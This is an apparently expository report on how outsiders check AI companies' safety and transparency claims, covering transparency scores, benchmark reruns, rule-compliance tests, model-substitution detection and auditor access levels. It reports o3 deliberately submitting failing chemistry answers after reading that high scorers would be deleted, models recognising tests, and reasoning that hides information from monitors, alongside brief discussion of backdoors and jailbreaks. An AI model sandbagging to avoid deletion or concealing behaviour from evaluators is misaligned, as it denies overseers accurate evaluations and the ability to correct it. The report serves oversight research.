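Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Their two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of 480 decisions, well below the rate for the transparency index, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments'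 vague wording. The companies averaged 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but they may have protected them without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. In this study, a company that kept a promise without disclosing it gets the same zero as one that broke it. Wang and colleagues argue that the companies could probably say more without helping thieves, since each security indicator was met by at least one company. They recommend that future agreements require companies to report what they have done, for example after six months.

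A promise also has to be specific before anyone can tell whether a company has kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, examines how specific the promises in 12 safety frameworks are, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a chemical or biological attack. Each framework receives between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

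Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent on having a process to find types of risk it had not already thought of, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is demanding, because other industries developed these practices over decades. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This is a fairer measure of what companies could do now. G42, an Emirati company, came third in the ranking with 24 per cent, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

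### Scoring reports about models' written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, because a model planning something harmful may write the plan down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about whether this monitoring still works.

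Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must match what the model actually computed. A monitor reading it must catch harmful behaviour, and must catch more than it would by watching the model's actions alone. They chose at least one disclosure for each condition from 21 possibilities, based on how informative it would be, how easily outsiders could verify it and how willing companies would be to publish it.

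All three companies received a "full" mark for reporting how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning, and "partial" marks on everything else. A partial mark typically means a company reported only one test or gave summaries instead of raw data.

The third condition shows why partial reporting can mislead. A model may reach an answer first and make up a justification afterwards. It may also use its written reasoning to carry out calculations that the words do not describe, or encode hidden information in its choice of words. Each problem needs its own test. For example, researchers can test for hidden information by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and checking whether the model does worse. None of the three companies publishes a full set of these tests, so a good result on one does not rule out the other problems.

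The marks record whether a company reported a result, whatever the result was. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitoring. The disclosure is fairly believable, like other admissions of weakness.

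The companies also define readability and faithfulness differently, so readers cannot easily compare their figures. Davies and Bearman allowed this by letting developers choose their own tests, partly to make it harder for them to optimise for one measure. But that freedom also lets a company pick the test that makes it look best. Most of the published figures come from the companies' own private tests, and Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the review.

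### What a point is worth

All four exercises generally give a company credit for making a statement, whether or not it is true. IBM, for instance, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. The scorers can confirm that IBM published the estimate, but they would need its accounts to confirm the spending. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then broke that promise by releasing its Grok 4 model without a model card. A score based on the framework alone would still give xAI credit for the promise.

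Scoring can even encourage empty promises, because a company that writes a stronger promise ranks higher whether or not it intends to keep it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it has no information to give. In 2024, the index gave companies credit for stating that they did not share something. Under the narrower 2025 rules, a company earns the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. This helps readers find the information, but it can make a high score misleading. The company Writer earned every available point for data on how people use its model, even though no company published detailed figures on the amount of use. The rule presumably explains part of Writer's score, since the company says its business customers hold much of the information.

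Companies can earn other points with little effort. All 13 companies in the 2025 index earned the four points for publishing terms of use, a log of changes, and rules on who may use the model and for what. Those points make up more than a quarter of the totals for xAI and Midjourney. In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made media, although half of the 16 made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

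Because every indicator in the transparency index counts equally, a company's total can also obscure the information a particular reader needs. Writer scored 72 points, more than double OpenAI's 35, but met two of the five indicators on risk, while OpenAI met three. OpenAI was also one of only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. For someone worried about dangerous models, the scores for risks and safeguards are much more useful than the total.

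EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, made a broader version of this complaint soon after the first edition. The critics had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions involved in it. They argued that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial service. GPT-4 had received half the points for basic facts and methods, although in their view OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it made the model. Releasing the weights and training data, which lets other researchers check many claims themselves, was worth only 3 points in 100.

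EleutherAI also predicted that the index would become "a mostly pay-to-win game", won by companies that could hire people to write documents. Effort does affect scores, but company size has mattered less than the critics expected. In 2025, Writer and AI21 Labs scored more than 20 points higher than Google, Amazon and Meta. The tougher questions also address part of the complaint about GPT-4, since OpenAI's o3 received no points for basic information about the model.

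What a company sells, and to whom, seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safeguards. Ordinary chatbot users rarely ask about these things. A high score may therefore reflect who a company's customers are more than how candid the company is.

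Companies with the most advanced models may also have more to lose from disclosure. Google told the index team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. It also said that describing its training data could help people tamper with it. The index gives a company with such a reason the same zero as one that did not bother to answer, although the first company's silence should count less against it.

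### What the scores are good for

Scoring developers against a table of 100 indicators reveals omissions that system cards rarely mention. It also shows when the whole industry leaves something out. In 2024, for example, no developer disclosed which parts of the economy its model affected or where in the world people used it.

Comparing companies also helps test their excuses for withholding information. In 2024, 96 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one developer, which makes it harder for the others to argue that disclosure is impossible. The same reasoning applies to security concerns. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their weights from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had both withheld information on other indicators for security reasons but evidently thought this information was safe to publish.

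Customers also have some use for such comparisons. Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers took part in the 2024 edition because customers had asked them how transparent their products were. A later section discusses whether scores change what readers believe about a company.

However, rankings are comparable only within a single assessment. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. These results are consistent, because Meta made firmer written commitments on some points while Google DeepMind did better on the wider set of practices.

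A few indicators in the transparency index require evidence that others can test. To earn the points for reproducible evaluations, a company must publish the code and the prompts (the inputs given to the model) so that others can rerun the test. In 2025, AI21 Labs and IBM did this for evaluations of capabilities, only IBM did it for risks, and no company did it for safeguards.

IBM reported its Granite model's results for seven kinds of harm on a scale where higher is safer. Scores ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. Granite's weights are public, so a sceptic can run the same tests and compare the results. The index point IBM earned for this disclosure is better evidence of credibility than a point for a cost estimate or a change log, because outsiders could prove IBM wrong. But the index team awards the point for publishing the materials, and someone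 outside IBM still has to run the tests.

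## Checking published claims from outside, without the company's help

Unlike IBM, the makers of most leading models keep the weights secret, so outsiders have only the access a customer has and whatever the company publishes. They can still rerun the company's benchmarks, test whether a model follows its maker's published rules, look for signs that a service is using a cheaper model than it advertises, and examine any code or instructions the company has released.

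### Rerunning benchmarks

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No rival had passed 2 per cent. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, ran the test itself. Gülen (2025) reported that o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems in that test.

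According to BusinessGhana, Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error with those numbers of problems. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, said the version on sale was a different model.

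OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the 25 per cent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company's published results in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The rerun therefore showed that customers could not buy what the announcement described, but it didn't show that the announcement was false.

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had commissioned FrontierMath and owned the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admitted that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. If a developer trains on a benchmark's problems, anyone who reruns the benchmark will get the same inflated score, so Epoch planned to withhold some problems from OpenAI.

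A larger gap appeared in 2026, this time because of the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, each from a different harness, the software that passes each game to the model and controls what it can remember. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting.

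OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 per cent. Many reports compared this with the 7.8 per cent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits that it made the same comparison. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 per cent for the newer model and 7.8 per cent for Sol.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for preferring its own harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ChatGPT uses both features, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move understates what customers get. But a common harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems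 right, since nobody can check a score without knowing which harness produced it.

ARC Prize's testing code is open and any developer can use OpenAI's features, so an outsider could repeat the comparison on the public games. Doing so might be expensive, because ARC Prize's runs on the semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

Claims that keep changing are also hard to check. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. A rival's score on FrontierMath dropped from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then rose to 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies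 should have to explain any later revision. Two Stanford researchers found that the system card did not give the number of questions in the test of invented answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the change from 4.2 to 2 per cent was within the margin of error.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A company can inflate a score without misreporting any single test by running many tests and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose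 this conflict of interest.

Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, each with a true rating of 1,200. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured rating has a random error, assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the average value of the highest measured rating.

| Versions tested | Average of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
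| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

The gain is due entirely to luck, but it can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Real versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest measured rating among 27 versions will average about 1,236. Roughly 25 of the extra 36 points are real, because testing helped the company find a better version, and 11 are luck. Choosing the highest-scoring version is sensible, but publishing the score used to choose it is a mistake. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the luck on average, so an outsider can correct the score without knowing how many versions the company tried.

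Rerunning a benchmark cannot correct for training aimed at it. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Someone who reran that benchmark would confirm the higher score, but would need to test the model on different kinds of questions to see how narrow the improvement was.

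### Testing models against their makers' rules

Researchers can also test whether a model follows its developer's published rules. They split the document into separate rules, write prompts that might lead the model to break each one, and collect the answers. They then use another AI model to judge whether each answer complied, since few teams could pay people to read thousands of them.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts per rule. It used a model from each company to judge that company's models, on the grounds that a developer's models should at least satisfy its own rules when its own model is the judge. OpenAI later published its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A third test, in *BMMS*, is by Rhodes and Singer (2026), who work at the company Confidential Core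 AI. They put each rule to the models in four ways, from a plain request to one designed to push the model into breaking it. Their figures in the table cover only "hard" rules, those worded as "must" or "must not".

| Test | Size | Share of answers that broke the developer's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 prompts; 16 models from six developers | Anthropic 18%, OpenAI 24%, Google 36% |
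| Guo and Wolfe | 596 prompts; six OpenAI models | GPT-4o 28%, GPT-5 Thinking 11%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 13% |
| Rhodes and Singer, hard rules only | 87 to 160 judged answers per model | GPT-4o 36%, Claude Sonnet 3%, Claude Haiku 0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the prompts differ in difficulty. For example, OpenAI used everyday requests without tricks. Google's score depends on a 2022 document that may no longer apply to its models.

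Rhodes and Singer report a more dramatic figure in their abstract, that GPT-4o failed 70.7 per cent of OpenAI's hard rules. They count a rule as failed if the model broke it at least once in up to four attempts. On that measure, a model that broke rules at random in 36 per cent of its answers would fail about 83 per cent of the rules, so 70.7 per cent is less surprising than it looks.

The version of GPT-4o that Rhodes and Singer tested was also 16 months older than the rules, so they ran the newer GPT-5.5 on half of the prompts. It broke OpenAI's hard rules in 31.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The two Claude models broke the same rules in only 22 and 23 per cent of their answers, even though a competitor wrote the rules. That comparison is harder for OpenAI to dismiss, even if the exact rates are too high. Rhodes and Singer acknowledge that turning passages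 into short rules often removed their qualifications, which makes violations look more common. They also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models tend to follow those rules best.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model judges the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models grade a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on hard rules was 22.5 per cent with one and 42.5 per cent with the other. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. An outsider can therefore have some confidence that one model follows a set of rules better than another, but should treat "36 per cent" as a rough figure.

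Sometimes the judge follows the wording of a rule too closely. One of OpenAI's rules told its models to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the judge failed models under this rule for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it.

### Rules that leave more to judgement

The CPR example helps explain why both companies have moved away from detailed instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in cases their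 instructions don't cover. A model that understands the purpose of a rule may handle such cases better than one that knows only the rule.

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that it is easier to check whether a model ever produces a banned kind of content than whether it has balanced two principles well. Even before Anthropic published the new constitution, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected that Anthropic let the AI decide how to weigh conflicting principles, so nobody could tell what behaviour the company intended.

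Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, show how large the problem was under the older, more detailed rules. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success, and gave them to twelve models. On the requests where the models' responses differed most, all five OpenAI models in the test broke OpenAI's rules together 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. The three judge models agreed only moderately about what counted as breaking the rules, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If capable judges cannot agree on what a document requires, a model's low compliance score may be due to unclear rules.

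A company can make a document about values easier to test by publishing difficult cases with the answers it wants. OpenAI has partly done this with 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. The researchers checked these notes against human judgements. Publishing such cases puts the company on record about them while leaving the model free to use judgement elsewhere. The test is limited, however, because the company chooses the cases. Chan also warns that pressure to publish good results could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out rules that are hard for their models to follow.

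### Testing which model is answering

All of these tests depend on the service running the model it names. Many firms sell access to models whose weights are public. They could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and a customer could not tell from a single answer.

The usual test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. One measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity of answers within one set to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result should be about zero if the same model produced both.

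Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and the advertised model answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and a cheaper one 40 per cent. Two answers from the advertised model match 58 per cent of the time, two from the cheaper model match 52 per cent of the time, and one from each match 46 per cent of the time. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the service uses the cheaper model for only a fifth of requests, it answers "yes" 64 per cent of the time, and the discrepancy between the service and the advertised model is about 0.007, which is 25 times smaller and can easily be hidden by random variation.

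*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same weakness in practice. When a substitute model gave a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the service in about 5 per cent of trials, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Because a dishonest service might also recognise test prompts and send those to the real model, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

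Honest services cause a different difficulty. They add their own instructions, discourage repetition or change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. All of these alter the text without any substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. It works in three steps:

1. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising its words are. The score is *z* = *S*/√*V*, where *S* is the total surprise beyond what the model would expect and *V* is the variance of that total.
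2. The tester finds the temperature at which these scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the answers together.
3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, the service fails.

The company tried the method on 26 services it considered honest, and the method falsely flagged none of them more than 6.9 per cent of the time. The company then simulated services that replaced 10 per cent of answers. With 200 requests, the method detected at least 69 per cent of these services in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and settings. But it never detected one of the substitutes, an earlier release of the same model, when the tester used ordinary customer settings, even with 400 requests. Each 200-request test cost less than 16 cents in fees.

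A service that fails the test may still be honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services replace a tenth of their answers. In the setting with the 6.9 per cent false-alarm rate, the method caught every substitution, so it would flag all 50. It would also flag about 66 of the 950 honest services if all of them were as prone to false alarms as the worst one. In another setting, where the false-alarm rate was at most 0.2 per cent, it would flag about 35 of the cheating services and at most about 2 honest ones. A tester needs to know which setting applies before accusing anyone.

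A more basic limit of the method is that the tester needs the advertised model's weights. Outsiders can use it to check a firm that resells an open model, but not to check whether OpenAI is serving the version of Astra that its system card describes. They can compare Astra's answers from month to month and notice a change, but they will not know which version the company tested. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which model it ran, could solve this problem if companies adopted it.

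### Published code, prompts and explanations

Some companies let outsiders read part of the system itself. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A system prompt is the instructions that a company places before every conversation.

In July 2025 Grok made a series of antisemitic posts. A recent version of its published prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later blamed older instructions that a software update had restored. The published prompt let outsiders identify a plausible cause within days, but they could not use it to determine exactly what text the model had received when it wrote the posts. Chan notes that the risk policy xAI published in August described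 no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt.

An outsider can test a published prompt by giving it to the same model through the developer's paid interface and comparing the answers with those of the public chatbot. A clear difference would suggest that the published version is incomplete. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that it is complete, because a hidden instruction might affect only a few topics.

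X's recommendation code presents the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published much of the code that selects posts for users' feeds. Readers soon found a label that recorded whether Elon Musk, the company's owner, had written a post. The company said it used the label only to collect statistics, and removed it. Outsiders could not tell from the code alone whether this was true, because Twitter had withheld the training data and the weights of the models that ranked posts. In January 2026 X published a newer version that relies much more heavily on a trained model. Its code reveals less, because the weights determine most of the ranking. Researchers can set up test accounts and compare their feeds with what they would expect from the code, but they cannot see the posts X passed over.

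Explanations of a model's internal mechanisms are even harder to check from outside. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small components that help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Other researchers have since found induction heads in many models with public weights. They can switch these components off and test whether the model gets worse at continuing patterns, which gives much stronger evidence than a diagram in a company's paper. In 2025 Anthropic released tools that let outsiders trace such mechanisms in open models.

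Successfully repeating a result on an open model supports the general finding, but not a claim about a particular closed model. For example, Yoon and colleagues reported certain signals in Claude Mythos 5 when it read repeated DNA, and biologists could look for similar signals in an open model. Finding them would make Anthropic's account more plausible, but if they found none, the most likely explanation might be that the open model was less capable.

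### What stays hidden, and models that recognise tests

None of these checks covers unreleased models or internal use, and they can rarely settle a question about training data. If Mythos 5 could reproduce a long passage from one of Mestre's unpublished drafts, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic had trained it on his team's text. Mestre would learn little if it could not, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data word for word.

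Even a released model may behave differently when it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned the testing in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, but in one experiment, researchers gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set.

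Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, an outsider will measure a failure rate of 1.8 per cent, about a third of the true one. Using more prompts would reduce random error but not this bias. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A bad result usually still counts against the company's claim, although a model might also misbehave because it has concluded that the situation is not real.

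Anthropic made the tests in its Petri tool more realistic by rewriting implausible scenarios and adding a filter for unrealistic ones, and both changes reduced how often models recognised a test. Outsiders can go further by using real conversations that people have agreed to share, though it is hard to make a dangerous request look ordinary. O'Brien argues that evaluators also need access to the model's internals, where they may be able to suppress its awareness of being tested and observe how it then behaves. For closed models, they can get this access only with the developer's permission.

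## What auditors need access to, and what each level lets them verify

A developer that gives auditors access beyond the public interface still has to decide what to show them. Each kind of evidence helps verify some claims but not others. The table draws on Brundage and colleagues, on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and on the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the British government's testers list what they need from companies.

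| Evidence | What an auditor can check with it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model can do a task, how often it makes a given error, whether it treats groups differently | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried |
| Output probabilities | The same things, with fewer tests | Why the model prefers one answer |
| Internal activations | Whether the model registers internally that it is in a test, or that its answer is false | Whether the detector works on unfamiliar kinds of deception |
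| Weights, with permission to retrain the model | How much a determined user could get out of the model | How the company made the model, and what other models it has |
| Training data | Whether particular texts or test questions went into training | Whether the company handed over all of it |
| Logs | How often something happened in real use, whether staff followed a procedure | Anything nobody recorded |
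| Staff interviews | How the company makes decisions in practice, where to look next | Anything staff do not know or will not tell |
| Models without safeguards | The worst the model could do if its safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work, which requires the released version |

Access to a model's output probabilities mainly saves auditors effort. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question 0.5 per cent of the time, an auditor who asks it 100 times has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing that answer. For short answers, an auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate directly.

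Access to a model without safeguards helps an auditor interpret a refusal. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and add filters that block some inputs and outputs. When the released model does not explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for both the version meant for release and one trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. It also wants to switch the filters on and off, retrain the model, and talk regularly with the company's own testers. A company can grant all of this without showing the auditor the model's internals.

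### The argument that outputs are not enough

The title of a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues states its conclusion: *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise some of its reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice reflects their own assumptions. Without knowing how a model works, they may also misjudge what caused an output. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

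Backdoors are hard to find by trying inputs. If the trigger is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 million billion possible phrases, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 317 years to get through them. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would change the model's response and use that to choose which inputs to try next, though this doesn't guarantee finding the trigger.

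Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider a model's outputs sufficient for measuring bias and for showing that the model has a given ability. But they think outputs cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. This is a position paper by two employees of a company, Lexsi Labs, but the argument holds if the model hides its objective well enough. Access to the model's internals would not necessarily settle the question, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that current interpretability methods cannot yet do so on their own.

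### Two scales, one for access and one for confidence

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". The Code does not specify what an evaluator should receive in each case, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three matching access levels (AL).

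| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, earlier versions, versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, and more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and retraining on the auditor's data | Also the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | "The state of the art" |
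| AL3 | Also activations, deeper forms of retraining, and the safety filters themselves | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

The matching is their own reading of the Code, which they acknowledge others could read differently. They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach. When they wrote in January 2026, practice often fell short even of AL1. Two outside evaluators had received less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators who get three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

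The AI Assurance Levels (AAL) of Brundage and colleagues, published the same month, have a similar abbreviation but instead rate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They cover the whole company as well as its models. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company states |
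| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, full training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
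| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company ran its own tests as described and followed its release procedure. AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor would expect to catch most deliberate concealment, such as a large training run the company had not mentioned. AAL-4 is for audiences who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

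They judged that current practice reaches AAL-1 at best, that AAL-3 is at least very difficult, and that AAL-4 is not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, in March 2026, as the first time a leading developer gave an outside evaluator employee-like access to its internal systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more access of this kind. METR's test produced the kind of evidence an AAL-2 audit would use, but its duration and scope were closer to AAL-1.

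An audit can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor might spend two months with full AL3 access to a company's best-known model and find nothing wrong, while the company's staff use a different model with far wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part, and they warn that auditors easily end up examining whatever is easiest. A company can also change its filters or instructions after the audit, or protect its public service well but its weights badly.

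Papers also draw the lines between levels in different places. Brundage and colleagues class the scores behind output probabilities as black-box access (AAL-1), while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Hurel and colleagues borrow the AL scale but move a model's raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. Readers of an audit report therefore learn more from a list of what the auditors saw than from the words "grey-box access".

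Neither scale helps much with a narrow question like Mestre's, which is whether his team's conversations with Claude went into its training data. If those conversations made up 100 documents in a billion, an AAL-2 auditor who sampled a million documents at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one. Searching the whole dataset for distinctive phrases from the conversations would be far more effective. That search would require evidence that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, but it wouldn't require a relationship lasting years or any access to the model.

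### How much access improves an audit

Companies and auditors argue mostly about access to the model, but auditors also need enough of the model's answers to analyse and the computing power to analyse them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each resource helps. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied what it could see, how many answers it got and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

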